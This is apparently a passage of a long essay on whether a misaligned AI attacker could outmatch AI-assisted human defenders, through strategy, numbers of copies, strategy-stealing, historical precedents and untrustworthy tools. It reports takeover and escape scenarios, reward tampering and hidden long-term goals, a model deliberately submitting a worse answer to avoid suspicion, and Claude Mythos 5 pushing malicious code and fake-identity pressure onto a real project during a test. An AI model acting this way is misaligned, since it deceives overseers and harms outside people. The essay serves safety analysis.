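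This resembles a small version of the two-company comparison, because the same AI engineer works under either a human or an AI. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant research first, had at least two of them attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the human standard.

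Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model would need about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better, but by an uncertain amount. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval extends down to 0.76, so it may not have been better than the experts.

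TasteVal shows that people with an excellent AI engineer can't always keep up with an AI leader. But the experts could not use AI to help them design experiments or interpret results, and AI-assisted defenders could. TasteVal therefore doesn't show how a model would do against a person with an equally good AI adviser.

The models' speed is also improving much faster than the quality of their final results. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing power they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not increased.

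Research judgment resembles strategy in some ways. A general with fuel for five reconnaissance flights and a researcher with 40 hours of computing both have to use limited resources without knowing what they will find, learn from the results and change course. But a dataset doesn't react to being studied, while an enemy can move its tanks after the flights or put out decoys. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, even though they define research taste to include picking problems worth solving. They deliberately selected tasks that gave quick feedback and were easy to verify.

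Models do worse on questions that only human judgment can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident ratings after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

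Models show the same weakness on METR's hard-to-score tasks, but they are improving. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, they rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

### Forecasting against the best human forecasters

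Forecasting is the part of strategy that researchers can score most fairly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

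In an October 2025 update, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, the best model at that point, scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and in a straight-line projection they catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The AI system that came third in the Metaculus Cup fits that projection.

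Narayanan and Kapoor expect noise to keep AI close to the level of trained people, so AI catching up would not in itself refute them. Their prediction would fail if models pulled well ahead, which could take several more years of results to establish. Forecasting is also easier than strategy in one respect, because nobody in the tournament is trying to deceive the forecasters.

### Contests with other agents

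Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and often betray each other. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Meta's system Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues examined about two dozen more games. Cicero kept winning, but it was poor at deceiving and persuading people. Its success came mainly from good moves on the board, which a computer can practice millions of times.

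Simulated crises are less useful for judging whether people or AI are better at strategy, because they often have no winner. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the teams of experts but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes misled opponents about their own intentions. No people played, so the games show that models can attempt this kind of strategy but not how well they would do against a human general.

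Business simulations test whether a model can stick to a plan. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread a delivery date and never recovered, and one tried to report the machine's daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Averages hide these failures, which may be more serious for an attacker that has to stay hidden than for a company, because a single bizarre email could expose the attacker.

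The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because researchers can run trials with many people. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. Participants followed the AI 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time. Those who accepted wrong answers lost money, so this is a mild case of an AI outdoing people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubted would happen. But the human persuaders had a financial incentive and no special training, and persuading someone to give a wrong quiz answer that loses them a small bonus is very different from persuading them to open a laboratory door to a stranger.

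Larger models may not be much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Model size mattered less than training specifically for persuasion, which made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an attacker that used them could eventually lose credibility.

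### Why a plateau is hard to observe

Suppose an AI strategist would beat the best human strategist 55 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 780 independent contests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual standard of statistical significance. They can arrange that many chess games, but not that many wars or ten-year rivalries between companies. Yet the advantage would matter if an attacker faced the defenders repeatedly. An attacker with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 equally important encounters would win most of them about 84 percent of the time.

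Luck also hides differences in skill when the stakes vary between encounters. If one encounter in a hundred decides the whole conflict, the better strategist can win nearly all the others and still lose. Historians then have only one result to explain, and they will attribute it to the winner's skill.

Most tests leave out the features that make strategy hard. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgment that few of its original tasks required models to use a limited resource efficiently, and that very few penalized mistakes. Even on well-defined tasks, performance becomes hard to measure when models can do nearly all of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

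A hostile AI would also have a reason to deliberately do badly on a test of strategy. Its developers might then wrongly conclude that its ability had leveled off.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

A fixed ceiling on AI looks less likely than it did in 2022. No measurement here shows models approaching the human level and then stopping. They have passed skilled people on tasks with quick feedback. They are still behind on tasks where feedback is slow or depends on human judgment, but they are mostly improving. Someone who believes in a ceiling could answer that the tasks with slow feedback are the ones that matter, and that models trained on quick feedback will never master them. The poor result on research proposals is consistent with that view, but also with a temporary lag.

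A ceiling that depends on today's training methods might not last long either. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI research could speed itself up. The change raised the model's probability that better research judgment alone could cause runaway progress from 51 to 88 percent, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that their eight tasks resemble work at the leading laboratories and that the recent trend continues.

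The idea that noise limits everyone fits the evidence better, since AI and the best human forecasters have similar scores so far. But it can't explain why models judge research proposals worse than people do, because people's results show that more skill is possible.

Most of the results, particularly the improvement on METR's judgment tasks, fit the view that AI's lag in strategy is temporary, but there is hardly any evidence from long contests against capable opponents. If the lag is temporary, AI could be well ahead of the best human strategists before defenders finish building protections that take years.

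## Numbers, speed and copying the attacker's plan

An attacker that plans no better than people could still win by putting far more minds to work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but nothing more. If enough of them coordinated against people, he argues, they could defeat all of humanity.

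### Several hundred million workers

Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system already has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky estimated that if the first human-level system arrived around 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took the computing requirements from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates them by comparison with living brains.

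Suppose, in round numbers, that training an AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The same amount of computing as training used could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 320 million years, or 320 million copies for one year. If each copy needs ten times as much computing, the number of copies falls to 32 million, so an error in the estimated computing per copy changes the estimated number of copies by the same factor.

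Several hundred million copies is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats that number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

Karnofsky thinks that switching off the servers the AIs run on would hinder them but not stop them, because they need only a modest amount of property that is safe from shutdown. They could recruit people who would rent servers in their own names, or make a company's data center appear to be doing the company's work. Limiting human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers might not help either, because a single escaped system could hack or rent some of the rest and copy itself there.

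The essay assumes from the start that AIs around the world coordinate with each other, including the ones people rely on for help. Without that assumption, a large population of AIs can help either side, because the defenders can run copies too and begin with nearly all the hardware. Numbers favor the attacker only if it gets control of more computing power, uses its share better, or turns the defenders' copies against them.

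### How many copies could run now

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They also tried a method closer to Karnofsky's, which assumes that matching a person takes as much computing as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. This gave only about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer.

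01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the whole world could support 6.8 million AI workers with 40-hour weeks. One of its three methods divides the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of an AI worker, so it measures how much AI work customers buy rather than how much the chips could do. Estimates differ so much that nobody can say whether a given attacker would have thousands of useful workers or millions.

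All these numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An attacker could therefore run more copies of itself without acquiring new chips, as long as it kept finding or stealing more efficient software.

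Even a small share of the world's computing power would now support a serious attacker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. One percent of that is at least 120,000, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. At that speed, an AI with ordinary strategic skill could do a year's thinking in about a week. If a ministry took a day to approve each response, the attacker would have the equivalent of 50 days to plan its next move.

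The defenders' tools can run as fast as the attacker, but waiting for people to approve their work slows them down. Governments could decide in advance which responses the tools may carry out without approval, though they would then give up some of the decisions they wanted to keep. Speed helps the attacker less when it has to wait for other people or for physical work. A chip factory takes years to build, and an official the attacker hopes to bribe may take a week to answer an email.

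Whether more copies would also make better plans depends on what causes the plateau. If the world is too unpredictable, a million strategists can't predict much further ahead than one. If the limit applies to each AI separately, a large group might exceed it by dividing up the work and rehearsing the defenders' responses. But copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so a million of them would add less than a million different people.

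### Ninety-nine groups against one

If the defenders begin with 99 percent of the world's resources and have AI as good as the attacker's, they may be able to keep their share by copying whatever the attacker does. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

In a unit-sum game, players compete for shares that always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the rules treat every player alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Suppose 100 players with equal resources play a game with both properties, and one of them is the attacker. The attacker chooses its action using some policy, which may involve chance. If the other 99 use the same policy, each making its own random choices, every player has an expected share of 1 percent, and the defenders together have an expected share of 99 percent.

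More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average. The proof works whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be, so defenders who copy the attacker don't need to know in advance whether, say, land or chips will be more valuable.

The guarantee is weaker for a slim majority. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a majority coalition can lose ground in a symmetric game. In one five-player example, each player starts with 20 percent and picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays 10 percentage points to each player in the smaller group. If two players cooperate by picking different colors, the other three start with 60 percent between them and finish with at most 50, whatever they pick.

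The defenders can also face a serious risk even when their expected share is 99 percent. If exactly one of the 100 players will win everything, and all are equally likely to, the defenders' expected share is 99 percent, but the attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over permanently. The theorem also assumes that the total stays the same, whereas a real attacker could destroy much of what both sides want.

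Taylor noted two practical difficulties with copying. First, it requires some knowledge of the other side's policy, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Second, the best action depends on circumstances. A hospital can't take the same actions as an AI hiding in a data center, so the defenders need to copy the attacker's way of turning its circumstances into a plan. Taylor did not know how to extract that from another agent's behavior.

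Christiano built on this result in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade equally well and give its owners the profits. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory in which one player uses a strategy that the other could have used.

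Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He also points out that besides copying a minority's plan, a large majority can stop the minority from doing something harmful.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano considers misaligned tools the most important failure. If every powerful AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a powerful AI would be a good plan only for someone who wanted paperclips. Several of the other failures he describes would also help an attacker of ordinary strategic skill, even if the defenders' tools worked perfectly.

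People are physically fragile. An AI could release an engineered plague, and the defenders could not do the same to it because software doesn't get sick. But the attacker depends on power stations and chip factories, and Christiano notes that the asymmetry could favor either side. An attacker planning for a long conflict would probably have to secure its own electricity before infecting the people who run the power stations.

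If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can also redirect it by persuading the user to want something else. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would accept living that way, and a government could hardly function.

Defenders also want to spend resources on hospitals, holidays and pensions, while an attacker can put everything into gaining power. If people hold 99 percent of resources and devote a tenth of that to the contest, while the attacker devotes all of its 1 percent, the attacker accounts for about 9 percent of the total effort. Christiano thinks this would give an AI a one-time advantage but not let it keep pulling ahead, and that a majority might recover the loss, for example by taxing those who save.

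Coordination could be harder to fix. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might merge them into a compromise and work as one, while 99 groups of people argue about who is in charge. Christiano is fairly optimistic, because people can vote, appoint trusted parties, share the proceeds or hold lotteries for control of pooled resources. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, added in the comments that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods but benefit from them equally. For example, an attacker can use the power grid and the internet without helping to protect either. It could also make threats and take risks that responsible governments would refuse to copy.

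Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument persuasive for a world where people hold 99 percent of the resources, have solved alignment and aren't fighting among themselves. He was less sure how the world would get there. In the scenarios that worried him most, people fail to solve alignment but deploy AI systems anyway, and unaligned AIs end up with most of the resources.

### Plans too subtle to copy

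The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in an exchange with Christiano. An unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that people can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could find a strategy in the same way the attacker did, so it wouldn't have to watch the attacker and imitate it.

Dai doubted that an aligned AI could copy an unaligned attacker's plan. The attacker plans toward a long-term goal of its own, while an aligned AI carries out its users' narrower wishes. Users may not realize that they need a particular reputation, location or slow-to-develop technology until it is too late to get it. Christiano answered that people could ask their AI for influence in general, and that if they saw others gathering more useful resources, they would want their AI to do the same.

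Dai replied that a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting better positions, but this doesn't help, because the only remedy is to hand every decision to another program.

A strategic plateau largely removes this problem. If the attacker plans about as well as the best people, experienced planners can come up with a comparable plan by asking what they would do in its place. They can also understand the reasons for a plan before they approve it. Organizations without planners that good can borrow a plan from one that has them.

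The plateau doesn't reveal the attacker's plan, however. Christiano's reply to Dai works best when both sides are trying to grow, because a defender who invests as cleverly as the attacker will keep pace without learning how the attacker invests. But investing equally well doesn't protect anyone from a virus. To stop an attack, the defenders have to guess which move is coming or prepare for many.

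Defenders may also understand a plan but be unable to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that knows its rival makes money by training a model on historical prices, but can't do the same without competent engineers. AI tools should help defenders most with carrying out plans, provided that defenders have enough of these tools. The other failures, from fragile bodies to poor coordination, would all remain, because none of them depends on the attacker being a better strategist than people.

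### One attacker and a thousand targets

In Taylor's game, 99 groups each match the attacker. Real defenders often can't arrange themselves that way, because they have specific places and systems to protect. Suppose an attacker controls 1 percent of the world's computing power, and 1,000 equal targets share the other 99 percent. Each target has 0.099 percent, so an attacker that concentrates on one target has about ten times its computing power, even though the defenders together have 99 times the attacker's.

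If each of the 1,000 targets had to match the attacker's computing power by itself, the defenders would need ten times the world's supply. In Barak's invented example, defense takes ten times as much hardware as attack. Defenders who can move their hardware to wherever the attack comes would then need 10 percent of the world's supply, but if every target had to hold that much separately, they would need a hundred times the world's supply.

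Sharing computing power fixes much of this. If every target gives a tenth of its computing power to a common reserve, the reserve holds 9.9 percent of the world's total. Together with what the attacked target has kept, that is about ten times what the attacker has. But the reserve's operators have to learn which target is under attack and respond before the attack is over. They also need permission to work inside the target's systems, which a bank or a foreign ministry might be slow to give.

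Delay does more harm if the attacker can use what it captures. Suppose it takes one target in the first week, adds that target's computers to its own, and speeds up in proportion to its computing power. If nobody reacted, it would control half of the world's computing power in about 40 weeks. It would take about seven weeks to double in size, so the defenders would have some time to notice, but they would have to recognize that separate incidents had a common cause.

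If one fix protects every target, it no longer matters that the defenders are spread out. When all 1,000 targets run the same flawed program, the defenders can work together to find the flaw and write one fix. That gives them a 99-to-one advantage in the search. Once every target has installed the fix, the attacker gains nothing by concentrating on a single target, because the flaw is gone everywhere.

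When defenders share software, the attacker can also use one flaw against all of them, so they have to find it first or install the repair before the attacker has worked through many targets. Some kinds of protection can't be copied, such as guards, which each pumping station needs for itself. How much the attacker gains from concentrating its effort therefore depends on how much of the defense is knowledge, which is easy to copy, rather than equipment, people and time at each site.

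### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger opponents. In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. He infers that a small AI might be able to do the same without inventing anything as exotic as self-replicating robots. He stresses that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

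Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan a campaign to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely completed it by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

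Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He thinks that 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practice. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders.

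Historians dispute how small the winning forces were. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), says the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies, and calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food, shelter and local knowledge. Kokotajlo himself puts the final assault at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, which makes the Spanish about 1 percent of the winning army.

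They also dispute the role of disease. When one of the first commenters raised it against Kokotajlo, he replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The economic historian Philip Hoffman largely supports him in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*. Smallpox killed the Aztec king, but enough warriors survived to hold out through a three-month siege. Hoffman also doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although some epidemic had killed their ruler and helped start a civil war.

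The most important dispute for this question is how much technology mattered. Hoffman reports that Pizarro's men, with no native allies at that point, overwhelmed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Four years later, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco survived a yearlong siege by more than 100,000 Incas. He credits much of this to weapons and the training and organization that made them effective. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend also treats technology as central to the conquest of Mexico, counting ships, horses and printing presses as well as guns. The political scientist J. C. Sharman disagrees in *Myths of military revolution*, calling the period's military innovations insignificant. He explains European expansion by local allies and, above all, by Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere.

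Kokotajlo says he didn't pick only the successes, because the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas and both fell. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions that found little and starved. But if Europeans usually deferred to the strongest Asian states instead of fighting them, as Sharman argues, a list of wars will make small forces look more successful than they were.

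If Hoffman and Townsend are right, these are poor precedents for an attack on AI-assisted defenders. The Aztecs had no steel blades or horses, whereas these defenders would have much the same tools as their attacker. If Kokotajlo is right about practice, a plateau in AI's strategic talent helps defenders less than it seems to. An AI no more talented than its opponents could still have rehearsed the conflict in millions of simulations, while most governments had never rehearsed it. Defenders can rehearse too, but they have to start before the attack.

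If Carballo and Sharman are right, the main danger is that the attacker will find human allies. Kokotajlo's talk describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a force starts small, wins a battle, and brings the losers into its army for the next one. An AI with 1 percent of the world's computing power might offer its services to a government losing a war or a company close to bankruptcy. The Tlaxcaltecs had sensible reasons to accept a similar offer, and they kept some autonomy under Spain for the rest of the century. But the Spanish broke their treaties with other allies once the Aztecs were gone.

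## Whether the defenders' AI tools can be trusted

Christiano considered misaligned tools the most serious reason that copying an attacker might fail. Suppose the defenders have 99 times the attacker's computing power. If a tenth of their AI systems worked for the attacker instead, the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1, and if half did, the attacker would be slightly ahead. Those systems would also know the defenders' plans and have access to whatever they were protecting.

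Barak and Edelman expected tools trained on short tasks to be fairly safe, because such training never rewards a sacrifice now for a gain later. In the comments, Christiano described two ways such a tool could turn against its users anyway.

### Tampering with the measurements

In the first of these comments, *Mechanism 1*, Christiano imagines a business that trains an AI to write code. People can judge the code by reading it and hearing the AI's explanation, or by running it, monitoring the servers and seeing what customers report in the first hour. They usually learn more by running it, especially when the AI is a better engineer than they are, so competition pushes businesses to reward measured results. But an AI can get good measurements either by writing good code or by making bad code look good, for example by falsifying customer reports.

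Christiano thought small cases would do little harm and would give researchers a concrete problem to work on. He worried more about a tempting fix, in which the business discovers the tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to repeat it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people later discover. In the second case it has to take into account what people will find out next month, even though the business only wanted good code today. If people keep training away every failure they catch, the remaining failures will be the ones they can't catch or can't reverse.

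Selection can have the same effect. Christiano supposes that 95 percent of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5 percent have long-term goals and wait. If each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the first group and none of the second, the second group's share rises to about 34 percent after one round and 84 percent after two.

Edelman doubted that businesses would let this happen. Managers would have to believe that the tampering wasn't hurting their profits, and hiding it that well would be very hard even for a superhuman AI. He expected some of the damage to come to light and alarm people. He also thought much of the harm from a bad tool would fall on its users, unlike carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. He compared a misaligned AI to a disloyal employee or careless accounting, which companies already spend money to avoid.

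Christiano agreed that tampering would probably leave users somewhat worse off. But he said a company can quickly train a capable model to stop any behavior people have noticed, without removing its cause. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. Christiano's wild guess, as he called it, was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

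Edelman's reply works better for ordinary business than for defense. A shop soon notices if its software loses orders, but a sabotaged intrusion detector causes a hospital no noticeable trouble until somebody attacks.

Developers can also change how they train AI tools. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner describes a method that rewards each step separately, according to an overseer's judgment of its long-term effects. An AI trained this way gains nothing by tampering now to collect rewards later. But Lindner says the AI can still misbehave within a single step to win approval.

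### Good behavior that protects a hidden goal

Christiano's other route begins with an AI that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. Whatever the goal is, the AI has a reason to do its assigned work as well as it can, because if it scores badly, training will change it and the goal may disappear. A great many long-term goals would lead to high scores in this way, but very few short-term goals would, apart from the goal of scoring well. Training could produce an AI with a long-term goal or one whose goal is to score well, and their behavior in training wouldn't distinguish them, because both do whatever scores best. Christiano called this problem speculative but plausible, and put the chance that it would become serious in time to matter and resist simple fixes at about 25 percent.

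Edelman also found hidden goals plausible, but thought training would tend to favor the honest AI. An AI with a hidden goal has to work out on each task how doing well serves that goal, while an AI that only wants to do the task can pick up good habits over many attempts. Developers might also be able to discourage long-term goals directly, if the part of a system that represents its goals is separate from the part that pursues them. Edelman's main point was that hidden goals would defeat the essay's argument only if they appeared almost every time, because otherwise people could use the systems without them.

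Christiano agreed that hidden goals would probably not appear every time, but people might be unable to tell which systems had them. If one model in ten had hidden goals, a government using ten independently trained models would have about a 65 percent chance of using at least one that had them. That might be tolerable if no single model could do much damage, but not if any of them could shut down the power grid.

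A plateau in AI's strategic ability gives defenders little protection against either route. The AI in Christiano's coding example may understand the business no better than a person does. An AI with a hidden goal only has to realize that bad scores lead to retraining. Hiding bad work is mostly a technical task, and both the attacker and the defenders' tools are superhuman at those.

### Models that side with their grader

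Researchers can now measure something close to what Christiano described. A grader is the program that scores a model's work in training. A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' goals behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about the grader.

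Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. Each copy then did coding work in which it could finish the task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the same two rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

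The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. But the trend appeared during the kind of training that has made models so good at technical work. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more of this training, because pleasing the grader works in almost any task.

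Their measure covers both of Christiano's routes but can't tell them apart. A model may want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Either kind of model could do well on a safety evaluation, because that is graded too. They also cite a case Anthropic documented in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the model was already considering what a later check might find.

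### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave several of them a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to TechSpot. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models made 19 attempts to hack outside parties. In the most serious attempt, which failed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project after it couldn't get the information it was looking for, and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

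AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, hadn't told them to stay off the internet, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI says these conditions don't reflect how the public uses such models. Its security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes.

To test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real target for part of the exercise, AISI replayed the situation with a summary edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. Its reasoning sometimes wrongly treated real targets as simulated,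 but never treated simulated targets as real.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from the same starting point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real. However, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

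Mythos 5 went too far to finish its user's task, but it wasn't serving an enemy. Anthropic found the same two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness, in its other incidents. A reckless tool could still hurt defenders badly, for example by breaking into an ally's network to trace an attack. The replays also suggest that defenders can't rely on asking a tool whether an action would be harmful. Tests before release gave little warning either. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

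### What users can specify and check

Kosoy doubted that people fighting AI hackers could tell their tools what "prevent hacking" means, which they would have to do even if the tools had no goals of their own. For example, a tool told to stop unauthorized access to patient records might do it by locking out half the doctors.

Barak replied that hacking is fairly well specified. Security researchers already catalog flaws, classify them and score how serious they are. If a tool reports a flaw, people can check the report by running code that exploits the flaw.

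Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for the objection but did not withdraw it. Specifying exactly what a realistic program should do would take enormous effort, and any proof about the program assumes that the hardware works as described. In biology, it is hard to see how anyone could verify that protective measures were foolproof. Barak said he wasn't relying on proofs and expected attackers and defenders to keep racing to find flaws, with AI helping both. Kosoy answered that the objection was about whether people can specify what they want, not who would win that race.

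Barak is right about finding a particular flaw, and Kosoy is right about making a system secure. A tool can demonstrate a flaw that it reports, but a report of no flaws gives the user nothing to test, because a careless or dishonest search produces the same report as a thorough one. In many defensive jobs, people can check only part of the work.

| Job | What users can check | What remains uncertain |
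|---|---|---|
| Find security flaws | Whether each reported flaw is real | Whether the tool left some out |
| Repair a flaw | Whether the old attack still works | Whether the repair created a new flaw |
| Design a vaccine | Whether it protects against a known pathogen | Whether it would protect against the attacker's pathogen |
| Suggest defensive projects | Whether each project is feasible | Whether a much better one is missing |

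Barak proposed using separate AI systems to check each other. One would write code, another would be rewarded for finding bugs in it, and others would deploy it and measure the results. Christiano expected people to do this too, but he compared it to laypeople supervising senior engineers who are building Amazon and care only about looking good that day. The engineers would criticize each other's proposals, and the laypeople would have to decide who was right. Christiano thought this might work if the gap in expertise was small, but he didn't find human experience with large gaps reassuring.

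Barak also described a weakness of AI judges. If developers train one model to predict which answers people will like, and then train another to maximize the predicted score, the answers improve at first. With too much training, the predicted score keeps rising but people like the answers less.

### Related models on both sides

Several checkers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss one harmful change in ten, all three will miss the same change one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the methods developers use to make AI safe would fail under the same conditions. Developers increasingly combine several imperfect methods, which helps much less if they all fail together.

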